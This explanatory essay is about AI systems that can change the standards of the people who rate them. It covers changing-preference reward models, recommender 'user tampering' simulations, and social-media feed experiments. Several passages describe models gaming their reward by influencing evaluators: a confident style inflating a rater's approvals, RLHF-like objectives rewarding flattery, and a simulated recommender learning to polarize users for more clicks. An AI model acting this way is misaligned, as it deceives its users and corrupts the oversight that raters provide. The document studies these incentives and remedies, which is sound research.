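The same method justifies nudging the man who grew to love his child. Before adopting, he values parenthood at 8 and childlessness at 12, but as a parent he would value parenthood at 128. Adopting therefore scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, against 12 for remaining childless. This rule may be acceptable for parenthood, but it would be dangerous for a system that can influence how enthusiastic people become. With these weights, any influence that raised the later value above 24 would make adopting outscore remaining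 childless, no matter how it did so.

Pettigrew lets people give less weight to a future self whose values seem alien to them, and none to one whose values they find morally abhorrent. That offers some protection, but Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, points out that the theory gives little guidance on which weights to use. She discusses a man who could commit part of his pension to charity now, knowing that in retirement he would rather spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew's method supports either choice, depending on the weights the man picks.

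Later approval can still be useful evidence. *Ethical deliberations about involuntary treatment*, an interview study with Swedish psychiatrists, cites research by others which found that most psychiatric inpatients who regained their decision-making capacity approved of the treatment decisions made for them while they lacked it. Doctors can check whether a patient understands and weighs information without asking whether she approves of her treatment, so they have an independent reason to trust her approval. There is no similar reason to trust Dennis's satisfaction with his new standard.

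### Reasons the person could examine

If every outside influence disqualified a judgment, teaching and therapy would disqualify the judgments they improve. Pugh reports a similar objection by the philosopher Françoise Baylis: if DBS threatens a patient's identity merely because it disrupts how their sense of self develops, so does every illness or other disruptive event, and the claim becomes trivial. Dennis's employer also influences him when it teaches him tax law, and it would be negligent if it didn't teach him.

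Whether an influence is acceptable may depend on how it works. Ammann (2023) argues in *1. Premise one* that human values are malleable, and later essays in the same series on value change argue that only some changes to them are legitimate. Suppose a man suspects that he is missing something in jazz, spends weeks listening to it and comes to love it. A woman comes to love it because she has joined a cult that uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members. The result is the same, so any objection must be to the process. Ammann looks at how far the person directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Someone who becomes obsessed with jazz because a recommender system keeps showing them videos about it would fall between these two cases.

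Whether the person can explain the change also matters. Pugh and colleagues expect patients to be able to make sense of changes from talk therapy more often than changes from drugs or stimulation, because talk therapy works by engaging with their reasons. The philosopher Marya Schechtman holds that a change becomes part of someone's own story only if the person can explain it and the explanation fits the facts. Ruth can explain her refusal by saying that the recovery would be too hard, but if she leaves out the stimulator, her explanation doesn't fit the facts.

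Dennis's case is harder, because the model influenced him only through words he could read and think about. He could correctly say that taxpayers want clear answers, but he had no way to find out how often the confident answers were wrong. An AI system can also mislead someone using only true statements, by leaving out those that count against its answer. So Dennis's changed judgment deserves authority only if he had a realistic chance of discovering that the reasons he was given were bad.

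### Consent and approval

Authenticity matters so much for patients because their consent is meant to give them the final say over their own treatment. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) mentions two possible grounds for giving people the final say over their own choices. We may owe their judgment respect, and they may be uniquely placed to know whether a choice makes them better off. Both grounds apply to Ruth, who will live with the result and knows better than anyone else how she would find life with or without the operation. Pugh and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill's view that a person's way of life is best "because it is his own mode". Ruth needs accurate information about the operations, but she does not have to choose the one her surgeons think best.

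A tax answer isn't justified by being Dennis's own way of doing things. The answers will affect other people's taxes, and he has no special access to whether they are correct. His approval has authority only to the extent that it reflects the quality of the work or the wishes of the people he acts for. He therefore needs to be both accurate and loyal to those people. If he grew fond of the model and approved answers that he knew would cost taxpayers money, he would be judging the answers accurately but still failing at his job.

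This changes which theories are useful. Judging a patient's true self by widely shared values is objectionable, but checking Dennis's work against other experts' standards is ordinary. Authenticity also gives little assurance that a rater's judgments are right. Dennis's colleague who has always disliked warnings gives authentic approvals, but many of them are wrong.

An influenced approval can also be right. Suppose Dennis first learns of a deduction from the model, which cites the rule. He looks up the rule, finds that it applies and approves an answer he would once have rejected. The model has changed his judgment and made it more accurate.

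How a judgment was formed still matters for its accuracy, because some kinds of influence lead to approval whether or not the work is good. Suppose half of the answers are good, and Dennis approves 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. Three-quarters of the answers he approves are then good. If the model's confident style leads him to approve 85% of the bad ones instead, that share falls to about 51%, hardly better than picking answers at random. He might feel equally sure of his ratings in both cases, and asking whether he stands by them would not reveal the difference.

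Consent and approval are harder to separate when people rate a system that serves only them. Suppose a woman uses an AI running coach. She may approve a training plan that is unsafe for her injured knee, because safety is a question of fact and she can get it wrong. But it is up to her whether to run marathons or jog with friends, so it matters whether the wish is really hers. If the coach has made her ambitious because ambitious runners give higher ratings, she may rate its marathon plan highly and be right that it suits what she now wants. A developer who compared her ratings with her race times would find nothing wrong.

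## A formal model of an evaluator whose standards can change

To train the running coach on the woman's ratings, a developer must choose whether to score its plans by the standard she held before the coach made her ambitious or the one she holds now. Most training methods ignore this choice because they assume that a person has a single, fixed set of preferences.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose standards change, partly because of the system, and compares eight rules for deciding which standards count. All eight have flaws. Some reward the system for influencing the person in ways the person has good reason to object to, and others allow the system to do almost nothing.

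### The parts of the model

The model extends the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task. At each step the world is in some state and the system takes an action. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action. A reward function assigns each step a number, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over a certain number of steps, called the horizon.

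A Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, adds the person whose evaluations supply those numbers. It has five parts:

- S is the set of states the world can be in.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in, and θ stands for any one of them.
- A is the set of actions the system can take.
- T is the transition rule. It gives the probability of each combination of next world state and next cognitive state (sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁), given the current ones (sₜ, θₜ) and the system's action aₜ.
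- Rθ is a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state. Rθ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) is the score that the person would give to a step if they were in state θ.

The system influences the person through T, because its action helps determine their next cognitive state. The family of reward functions also lets a person in one state judge what happens to them in another. Someone sober can say what they think of being served another drink when drunk, and their drunk self may disagree.

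Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available method for learning evaluations would produce if a developer applied it to that person now. This function therefore reflects the person's moods and false beliefs as well as their preferences. The researchers doubt that any method will filter out the moods and false beliefs to find one true reward function, or that one even exists.

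They also assume that the designer already knows every reward function and how the person moves between them. Real developers would have to learn this by asking or observing people, and *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that measuring people's preferences can change those preferences. But the assumption strengthens the result, because the problems below remain even when the designer knows everything about the person's standards.

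### Bob and the conspiracy content

In the paper's main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. The content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original cognitive state. He scores each action as follows:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| By his original standards | +10 | −100 |
| By his altered standards | −100 | +100 |

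Each row also covers what Bob would want in the other state. The system should never show him such content by his original standards, even if he has become a conspiracy theorist, and should always show it by his altered standards, even if he has stopped being one. No policy is best by both sets of standards, which makes the case "normatively ambiguous" in the paper's terms.

Suppose the system's score at each step comes from the standards Bob holds at that step. The first step of influencing him scores −100 because he still has his original standards. His standards then change, and each further step of influence scores +100. Leaving him alone scores 10 at every step. Over n steps, influencing him totals 100n − 200 and leaving him alone totals 10n, so influence has the lower total after two steps (0 against 20) and the higher total from the third step on (100 against 30 after three).

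One could argue that if becoming a conspiracy theorist is so bad for Bob, the first step should carry a larger penalty under his original standards. Over 100 steps, that penalty would have to exceed 8,900 points to make influence unprofitable. But if we may inflate the scores under his original standards to get the result they favor, we may do the same for his altered standards, and there would never be a reason to stop. Adding the two sets of scores together also assumes that a point means the same in both states, which many economists and philosophers dispute.

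The numbers don't determine which standards deserve authority either. In another example, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to work out when she is tired and scrolling through her phone. In that state, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. A nudge energizes her, and she then scores nudges at +100 and being left alone at −100. These numbers are the same as Bob's, yet many people who side with Bob's original standards would side with Diana's energized ones. A formula that uses only the scores and transitions has to treat the two cases alike. To tell them apart, a designer would need the kind of information that philosophers look for in patients, such as how the change came about and what else the person values.

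### What counts as influence

Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, which does nothing at every step, as their baseline. Under this policy, each possible sequence of the person's cognitive states θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on has a certain probability. Any policy that changes these probabilities influences the person.

An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person. If two policies tie for the best score and one does not influence how the person develops, the objective creates no influence incentive.

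The definition of an incentive includes side effects. For example, an objective might reward a system only for acting as randomly as possible. The score does not depend on anyone's standards, so a causal diagram would show no path to it through the person. But if random actions happen to change people, every optimal policy will change them, and the definition counts that as an incentive. This is broader than the ordinary meaning of "incentive", but it suits oversight well enough, since a rater whose standards have drifted is a less reliable judge whether or not the drift raised the system's score.

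### Eight objectives

An objective assigns a number to a whole trajectory, which is everything that happens to the world and the person from the first step to the last. Choosing an objective means choosing whose standards count. In the table, rₜ(θ) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ would give to step t. The person starts in θ₀ and ends in θₙ, and Σ is the sum over all steps. The last column assumes that Bob starts with his original standards and that the horizon is at least three steps.

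| Objective | What the system maximizes, on average | Best policy for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ rₜ(θₜ) | Influence him |
| Final reward | Σ rₜ(θₙ) | Influence him |
| Initial reward | Σ rₜ(θ₀) | Leave him alone |
| Privileged reward | Σ rₜ(θᵖ), where the designer picks θᵖ | Depends on the designer's pick |
| Natural shifts reward | Σ of rₜ(θ), averaged over the states θ he might have been in at step t under inaction | Leave him alone |
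| Constrained real-time reward | Σ rₜ(θₜ), using only policies that do not influence him | Leave him alone |
| Myopic reward | rₜ(θₜ) for the current step only | Leave him alone |
| Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability (ParetoUD) | No single sum: Σ rₜ(θ) must be at least as high as under inaction for every θ | Leave him alone |

Under most of the objectives, the system does not influence Bob, but his case is easy because he starts with the standards that most people would want the system to respect.

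**Real-time reward** is based on the idea that each moment should be judged by the standards the person holds at that moment. Carroll and colleagues consider this the closest match to recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks, since each click reflects the user's state at the time.

Real-time reward can favor influence that a person rejects in every cognitive state. Suppose someone initially scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and after being influenced scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. They prefer inaction by 5 points in both states. Four steps of inaction total 20 points, while three steps of influence followed by one of inaction total 0 + 20 + 20 + 25 = 65. The second total is higher because influence moves the person into a state where they rate everything higher, much as a higher voltage did for the patient in Tübingen.

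The **final reward** objective lets the person judge everything at the end, when they are often better informed. But this removes the −100 for the first step, which was the only thing that kept the system from influencing Bob. Even over a single step, influencing him now earns 100 and leaving him alone earns 10. Standard RLHF can resemble this objective, because a rater judges an answer after reading it, when the answer may already have affected their judgment. On this view, flattery and an authoritative tone are ways of producing a θₙ under which the rater approves.

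A system that maximizes the **initial reward**, which is based only on the person's first standards, gains nothing by making them easier to please. However, it may keep the person's standards from changing when they should. If a developer had measured Bob's standards after he became a conspiracy theorist, the policy with the highest reward would keep him one. If he returned by chance to the standards he held before, the system would influence him again. Measuring his standards again from time to time might not help, because he would probably say he wanted to stay as he was.

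A thought experiment based on the cooperative cooking game *Overcooked* shows that real-time and initial reward can go wrong in different ways. A robot helps a human player who at first enjoys only delivering finished soups, but comes to enjoy any task by doing it. Each soup takes three onions and one plate, so a player who enjoys handling onions has more to enjoy. Under real-time reward, the robot might block the plates until the player gives up and starts carrying onions. Under initial reward, it might stop the player from ever picking up an onion, even when the player's help with onions would raise the team's score, because the player could start to like handling them.

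Maximizing initial reward can also lead people to abandon the standards that reward is based on. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing poetry, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life. By his initial standards, the assistant should get him to write and keep him writing. By the standards he would then hold, he would score his life at −10 per step. In other examples of this kind, the loss could be arbitrarily large.

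Derek's case also shows that final reward can lead to odd results. The best policy under it is to encourage him at every step except the last, because stopping then restores his old ambition, and he ends up approving of all the poetry.

**Privileged reward.** The designer may believe that a person judges best in one cognitive state, such as when they are calm and fully informed. If that is right, and the designer can work out what the person would say in that state, there is nothing wrong with this objective. But the model does not specify which state to choose, and a designer who picked Bob's altered standards would get a system that always influences him. Privileging a standard also doesn't ensure that the person keeps it. If the designer privileges Derek's ambition, the assistant will still turn him into someone who lacks it.

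The **natural shifts reward** uses the standards the person would have developed without the system, which avoids freezing their first ones. If Bob would have lost interest in conspiracy theories anyway, the system would have to take that into account. But the objective gives no weight to improvements that only the system could bring about. Diana would have stayed tired without the trainer, so the objective never uses her energized standards. It also doesn't help Derek, who would have kept his ambition if left alone.

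In another example, a user who trusts a recommender scores clickbait above ordinary news, but becomes disillusioned after seeing it and gets less out of the recommendations. The user would have kept trusting the recommender if it had shown only news. Natural shifts reward therefore scores clickbait as a trusting user would, so a recommender optimizing this reward keeps serving clickbait long after the real user has stopped trusting the recommender.

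**Constrained real-time reward** lets the system respond to what the person wants at each moment, but only in ways that leave their standards to develop as they would have if the system had done nothing. It handles Bob, Derek and the clickbait well, but it leaves Diana on the couch and would rule out much of what people want from a tutor or a therapy chatbot. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

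A system with myopic reward looks only one step ahead, so it has no reason to accept a reward of −100 from Bob now to get +100 later. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, it will show him more conspiracy content. It will also serve clickbait to a user who still trusts it, because the user becomes disillusioned only later. Myopic reward also makes the system less useful, since many good plans take several steps to produce results.

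The last objective, **ParetoUD**, allows influence only through unambiguously desirable policies, which score at least as well as inaction by every reward function the person could come to have. Among those policies, the system picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other raises the score by one reward function without lowering it by another.

Over three steps, inaction scores 30 by Bob's original standards and −300 by his altered ones. Showing him the content once would raise the score by his altered standards to −100 but lower the score by his original standards to −80, so the system is not allowed to do it. The system can do more to help Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor would prefer whichever career Taylor ended up in. But whether stuck, a cook or a teacher, Taylor thinks staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system is allowed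 to push Taylor toward either career.

Cases like Taylor's may be rare. The more a person's possible standards disagree, the fewer actions the system is allowed to take, and often only inaction is left. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if a system has no unambiguously good actions available, its designers should ask whether to build it at all.

Agreement between a person's earlier and later preferences can also be misleading. Pettigrew describes a prospective father who would prefer parenthood both before and after adopting, but would rate his life much lower afterwards. ParetoUD would allow a system to push him into adopting, because it never compares scores across cognitive states. Comparing them would introduce the unit problem that real-time reward has, so the designer has to accept one difficulty or the other.

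### Long and short horizons

Bob's case suggests that influence becomes more attractive the longer the system has to benefit from it. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a class of deterministic DR-MDPs with finitely many states and two reward functions. In this class, the system can permanently switch the person from the first reward function to the second by taking a particular action in a state it can reach.

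Suppose that, over an unlimited future, the system can earn a higher average real-time reward per step after influencing the person than the best average it can earn by never influencing them. By the theorem, real-time reward then creates an influence incentive whenever the horizon is long enough.

This is because bringing about the change loses a fixed number of points, while the benefit grows with every step. Suppose that influencing someone loses 1,000 points and then earns one extra point per step. After 1,000 steps, the gain outweighs the loss. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, because doing nothing restores his original standards, but the same arithmetic applies to him.

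A developer might therefore shorten the horizon, which removes some incentives for influence. With a horizon of two steps, a system that maximizes real-time reward doesn't influence Bob. A system also can't learn a form of influence that takes ten steps if it is only trained with a horizon of five.

But short horizons also leave out the harmful later effects of influence. Clickbait increases reward over one step, but not over a horizon long enough to include the user's disillusionment. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A longer horizon could also allow a recommender to learn that addicted users watch more, which may create a new incentive to make users addicted.

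There may be no safe horizon between short and long ones. In one constructed example, the system either does nothing and earns 1 point per step or commits to influencing the person. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. It scores higher than doing nothing only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A developer who tested this system at 5 steps and at 20 would find no incentive to influence the person in either test.

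It can even be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a recommender chooses one video at a time, based on predictions of how long the user's whole session will last. The session's length also depends on the videos the recommender shows later, and its developers keep retraining the predictions on sessions it has already shaped. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads this seemingly myopic recommender to the same policy as planning over the whole session.

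### Beside the clinical strategies

Doctors face a similar choice when a patient decides one way with the stimulator on and another with it off. Most of the five strategies that Meier and D'Sa propose resemble one of the eight objectives, although neither paper makes the comparison.

Following the latest decision resembles final reward, since both give authority to the person's last state. Following the earliest decision resembles initial reward, and both depend heavily on when someone first asks. Ruth's cancer might have appeared while her device was off, and a developer might first measure Bob's standards after he had become a conspiracy theorist.

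Following the patient's usual device state is like privileging one standard, but the clinical rule would need rewording before anyone gave it to an AI system. Ruth's usual state is the one she spends most of her time in, and nobody put her in it to get a particular answer about her cancer. If Bob's usual state determined the score, a system with ten steps could show him the content at every step. He would then hold his altered standards for nine of the ten steps, and the system would earn 1,000 points by those standards.

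Redesigning the options until the patient makes the same choice in both states resembles ParetoUD. The clinical version is stricter in one way, because Ruth has to pick the same operation in both states, whereas Taylor only has to prefer both careers to being stuck. Both approaches can run out of acceptable options. Ruth's surgeons could then switch to one of the other strategies, while a system trained on ParetoUD would do nothing.

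None of the eight has a counterpart to confrontation, in which patients respond to the reasons they gave in the other state. Each reward function scores what the system does and what happens in the world, so the −100 Bob gives to the content is the only way to express what he thinks, by his original standards, of coming to hold the altered ones. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest letting reward functions score changes from one reward function to another. Kanwal and Tran similarly want to judge the path a person's preferences take, including whether the person endorses it on reflection.

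Such additions would represent a verdict on the change, but in a confrontation Ruth also hears her earlier reasons, and she may find an answer to them or change her mind. A model would also have to represent those reasons and how hearing them affects her.

### When the rule becomes a target

The weaknesses of a clinical strategy are mostly accidental. If a hospital follows each patient's latest decision, some patients will make that decision on an unusual day. Ruth's stimulator will not start lifting her mood before the last consultation just because the rule makes that consultation decisive. A surgeon who wanted her to accept the larger operation could schedule the meeting for when her device was off, but would have to do it deliberately, and colleagues could notice.

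When an AI system is trained on the judgment treated as decisive, it can learn to influence that judgment. Under final reward, any output that makes the last judgment more favorable earns more reward, so training reinforces it even if no one intended to influence the person. A rule that works for a hospital may therefore fail for an AI system, even if the people involved are equally easy to sway.

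Real-time and final reward depend on judgments that people haven't made yet when the system acts, so the system can increase its reward by influencing them. Initial reward depends on a judgment the person has already made, which the system can't change. The system can still pursue that judgment too far, as it does with Derek.

This protection lasts only as long as developers keep using the old judgment. Once they collect new ratings from the same people and train on those, the second round starts with the raters' standards as the system left them at the end of the first. Each round may look like initial reward, but over several rounds the system can earn a higher score by changing its raters' standards.

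## Recommender systems that shift what their users want

Recommender systems keep collecting clicks from people whose interests they may already have changed. Researchers have simulated systems that learn to exploit this influence. Field experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X have since measured how much the ranking of posts changes users' attitudes.

### Clicks as reward

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes how developers usually turn recommendation into a reinforcement learning task. The state is what the system recently showed the user and what the user clicked. An action is the next item or list of items to show. The reward comes from clicks, likes or similar behavior, so the user is also the evaluator. A discount factor between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. At 0, only the immediate response matters, while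 near 1, a click many steps later counts almost as much as one now.

The user's interests are a hidden variable, because they affect future clicks but the record does not contain them. Suppose two students have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one because she cares about politics and the other because his friends were in the photos. Their records are identical, but she is more likely than he is to click on an article about federal politics.

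A recommender system can increase engagement by changing a user's interests, because some interests are easier to satisfy than others. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) points out that a platform may have more content for some interests, and that strong preferences may produce more engagement than weak ones. As in Bob's case, a system that plans far enough ahead can accept a loss now, here fewer clicks, in exchange for more clicks later.

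Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. To define it, they compare the policy the system learned with the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on what users want. The system exploits user tampering if the two policies ever recommend different things in the same situation. A system can therefore change its users a great deal without meeting the definition, as long as it would have made the same recommendations anyway.

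One remedy is to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's preferences, rather than for her actual clicks. The system would then get no extra reward for changing what she wants. But if she became interested in politics on her own, the system would go on showing her very little political content, because the model would be out of date.

### Simulated audiences that drift

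*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) begins with a system whose developers score it on how accurately it predicts clicks. The system can score better by improving its predictions or by ending up with more predictable users, either because users' interests change or because the less predictable users leave. For example, a news site that runs inflammatory articles may drive away moderate readers and keep the extreme ones, which can make it look as if the recommender has improved.

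Developers might hope to prevent this by training the system to maximize only its current reward. Krueger and colleagues tested this approach in a simple game with no users. In each round, the system either cooperates or defects. Defecting raises the current round's reward by half a point but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A system that maximizes only the current reward should always defect, so cooperation is a sign that training has favored later rewards.

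Ordinary short-sighted learners nearly always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a system at once, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best, and varies their settings. With large populations, the systems often learned to cooperate, although the reward had not changed. Copies that had cooperated earlier were in a better position when selection took place. Q-learning, another common method, sometimes failed even without selection. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

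Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Showing a type of user an article always increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked the top article came back more often. Over 20 pairs of runs, population-based training improved accuracy faster and made users' interests change faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in systems with an accuracy above about 60%, which suggests that weaker systems could not exploit the chance to change users' interests. Because the drift itself was built into the simulation, the finding is that the training method can increase it.

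They proposed a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the systems among separate copies of the environment, so that a system that gives up reward to change its users leaves the benefit to the next system. This largely worked in the simple game but not on the simulated news site. The failure matters for companies that choose between versions of a recommender by comparing their results over several weeks. Even if each version looks only one step ahead, the comparison may favor versions that have made their users easier to predict.

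### Polarizing users to earn clicks later

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that shows a user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each simulated user has a probability of clicking on articles from each source. A "strong left" user, for example, starts at 0.4 for left-wing articles and 0.1 each for centrist and right-wing ones. Whenever the system shows a left-wing user a right-wing article, that user's probability of clicking on left-wing articles increases by a random factor, up to a maximum of 0.75. Right-wing users respond to left-wing articles in the same way, becoming more likely to click on right-wing ones. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views made some people more polarized.

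If the factor were always 1.1, showing the strong left user only left-wing articles would produce 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. Showing seven right-wing articles first would bring the user to the maximum and produce about 0.7 clicks along the way. The remaining 23 articles would then produce 23 × 0.75 = 17.25 clicks, for a total of about 18.

The trained system learned this strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the user's political side, the second quarter showing mostly articles from the opposing side, and the second half showing articles the user now agreed with more strongly. It used the strategy on both left-wing and right-wing users, including some whose profiles had not appeared in training. It did not use it on the centrist user, because the simulation provided no way to polarize that user.

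A much cruder policy earned similar rewards. It recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had earned the most clicks. Even so, training repeatedly produced the polarizing strategy. The result shows that a standard algorithm can learn to polarize users where doing so is rewarded. It is little evidence of how often such cases arise, because the researchers built the polarizing effect into their simulated users and gave the system only three sources.

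### Estimating a shift and penalizing it

Carroll and colleagues wanted developers to predict, before releasing a recommender, how it would change its users. Their 2022 method starts by using logs of what users saw and chose to learn how preferences change. The logs do not record the preferences themselves, so a neural network estimates them from each user's history. A fixed formula then turns the estimate into a prediction of the user's next choice, and training adjusts the network to make these predictions match the choices in the logs.

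The formula represents a user's preferences *u* and an item *x* as lists of numbers. Their product *u·x* measures how much the item appeals to the user, and the probability that the user chooses it is proportional to e^(β*u·x), adjusted for how common such items are in the list. A user with a high β almost always picks what appeals to them most.

The developer can then predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences by running it for many rounds with many simulated users. In each round, the recommender offers a list to a simulated user, the network and formula produce a choice, and that choice is added to that user's history. The new recommender may create histories unlike any in the logs, so the predictions should be better if the logs come from a variety of recommenders.

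The developer then compares the predicted preferences with a baseline that seems safe. This could be the user's initial preferences or "natural preference shifts", the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations. Suppose a user comes to value a political video at 9 points but would have valued it at 3 after the same time with a random feed. The 6-point gap is a reason to look into the change, though it does not prove that the change is bad.

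Finally, the developer trains the recommender to keep such gaps small. Its score for each item becomes a weighted sum:

*r*(current preferences) + ν₁ *r*(initial preferences) + ν₂ *r*(natural preferences)

This combines the real-time, initial and natural shifts rewards from the formal model. A recommender can still gain reward by changing its users, but it loses reward if they end up choosing things they would not otherwise have valued.

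Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose choices became more predictable, and so more profitable to the recommender, if they came to hold certain preferences. They weighted the three parts of the sum equally. The table shows the average total value of the items users chose over a session, judged by each set of preferences.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
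|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender produced the most engagement, but users ended up choosing things they would originally have seen no value in. The penalty corrected this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The paper calls this loss slight, though it might be significant for a company that depends on advertising.

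These recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. A real company would want to train on the learned model instead, to avoid experimenting on people with an unsafe recommender. When Carroll and colleagues trained on the learned model, the penalty raised the sum of the three scores from 3.36 to 15.52, so it still helped despite the model's errors.

Real users would be harder to model because events and beliefs unrelated to the feed also change their minds. The researchers also chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive.

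### Switching the algorithm off at Facebook and Instagram

Real feeds would work like the simulated ones only if ranking changed what users want, that change raised the system's reward, and the system learned its policy because of that gain. Field experiments mostly address the first condition, and they measure political attitudes, which are only part of what a recommender might change.

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, for three months during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content, and those on Facebook saw less uncivil content. But their political knowledge, positions on issues and affective polarization (hostility toward the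 opposing party) did not change significantly.

Two related experiments also found no effect on polarization. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment with 23,377 users that reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third for three months. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably. The other experiment, described in Iyer's (2023) *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds.

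Iyer lists possible explanations for the null results. Three months may be too short, and people with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose feeds were algorithmic. Ranking may also affect what people post, as Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few users cannot detect this, because everyone else still posts for an audience that the algorithm selects.

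*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found some evidence of an immediate effect. It compared tweets selected by an engagement-based algorithm with tweets from a chronological timeline. People felt worse about their political opponents after reading the algorithm's selection, but the study could not determine whether the feeling lasted.

The algorithm may also have changed people before the experiments began. Participants in the chronological-feed experiment had been using algorithmic feeds, so switching the algorithm off would not reveal any effects that persist.

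### Switching it on and off at X

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of moving users onto the algorithmic feed and of moving them off it. In the summer of 2023, they recruited active US users of X, formerly Twitter, and 4,965 completed the study. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and the rest the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, so some people switched feeds and others kept the one they had.

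Switching the algorithm on increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. About 25% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these views. Neither switch changed people's party allegiance or affective polarization.

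The accounts people follow may explain the difference. The algorithm showed users more posts by political activists and fewer by news organizations, and those who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts they would still see in a chronological feed. After seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in these users' chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, says in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) that nobody had documented this asymmetry before.

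The experiment does not directly show that the effect is irreversible, because no participant had the algorithm switched on and then off again. The two switches were tested on different people. Those who started with the chronological feed were somewhat older and more educated. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but the groups may also have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. A better test would switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people, and ask for their views each time.

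If the effect persists, an on/off check like the one Meier and D'Sa propose for patients with stimulators could miss it. An X user whose views had shifted might give the same answers with the algorithm on or off, because after it is switched off the user still follows the accounts they followed while it was on.

### Changing what the algorithm promotes

Researchers can also rearrange an algorithmic feed without switching it off. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this in a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users before the 2024 US election. After three days without changes, a browser extension moved posts up or down the feed if they expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility toward political opponents.

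People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the opposing party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers compare each effect to about three years of change in these feelings in the United States. Anger and sadness also changed while people were using the feed, but not in the survey afterward. About three-quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so people may not be able to report this kind of influence.

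*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge (2026)* tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit over six months, with 9,386 users. On average, the rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.03 standard deviations, a very small effect. Many participants removed the browser extension before the end, and 5,294 still had it on January 10.

There is good evidence that ranking can change political attitudes, at least on X, although the effects are small and depend on what the ranking promotes. The evidence does not show that these changes benefit the recommender.

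### Whether the change pays, and whether training sought it

When Gauthier and colleagues switched on X's algorithmic feed, both engagement and conservative views increased. But posts in that feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, so people may have used X more just because the posts were more engaging. In their 2024 preprint, Piccardi and colleagues found that attitudes changed without a significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. The rankings in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* reduced use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased use of X by 0.32 minutes.

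None of these experiments isolates the effect of the changed attitudes on engagement, because the groups were seeing different posts when the researchers measured it. A cleaner test would use two feeds to move people's attitudes apart, then give everyone the same feed and compare their clicks.

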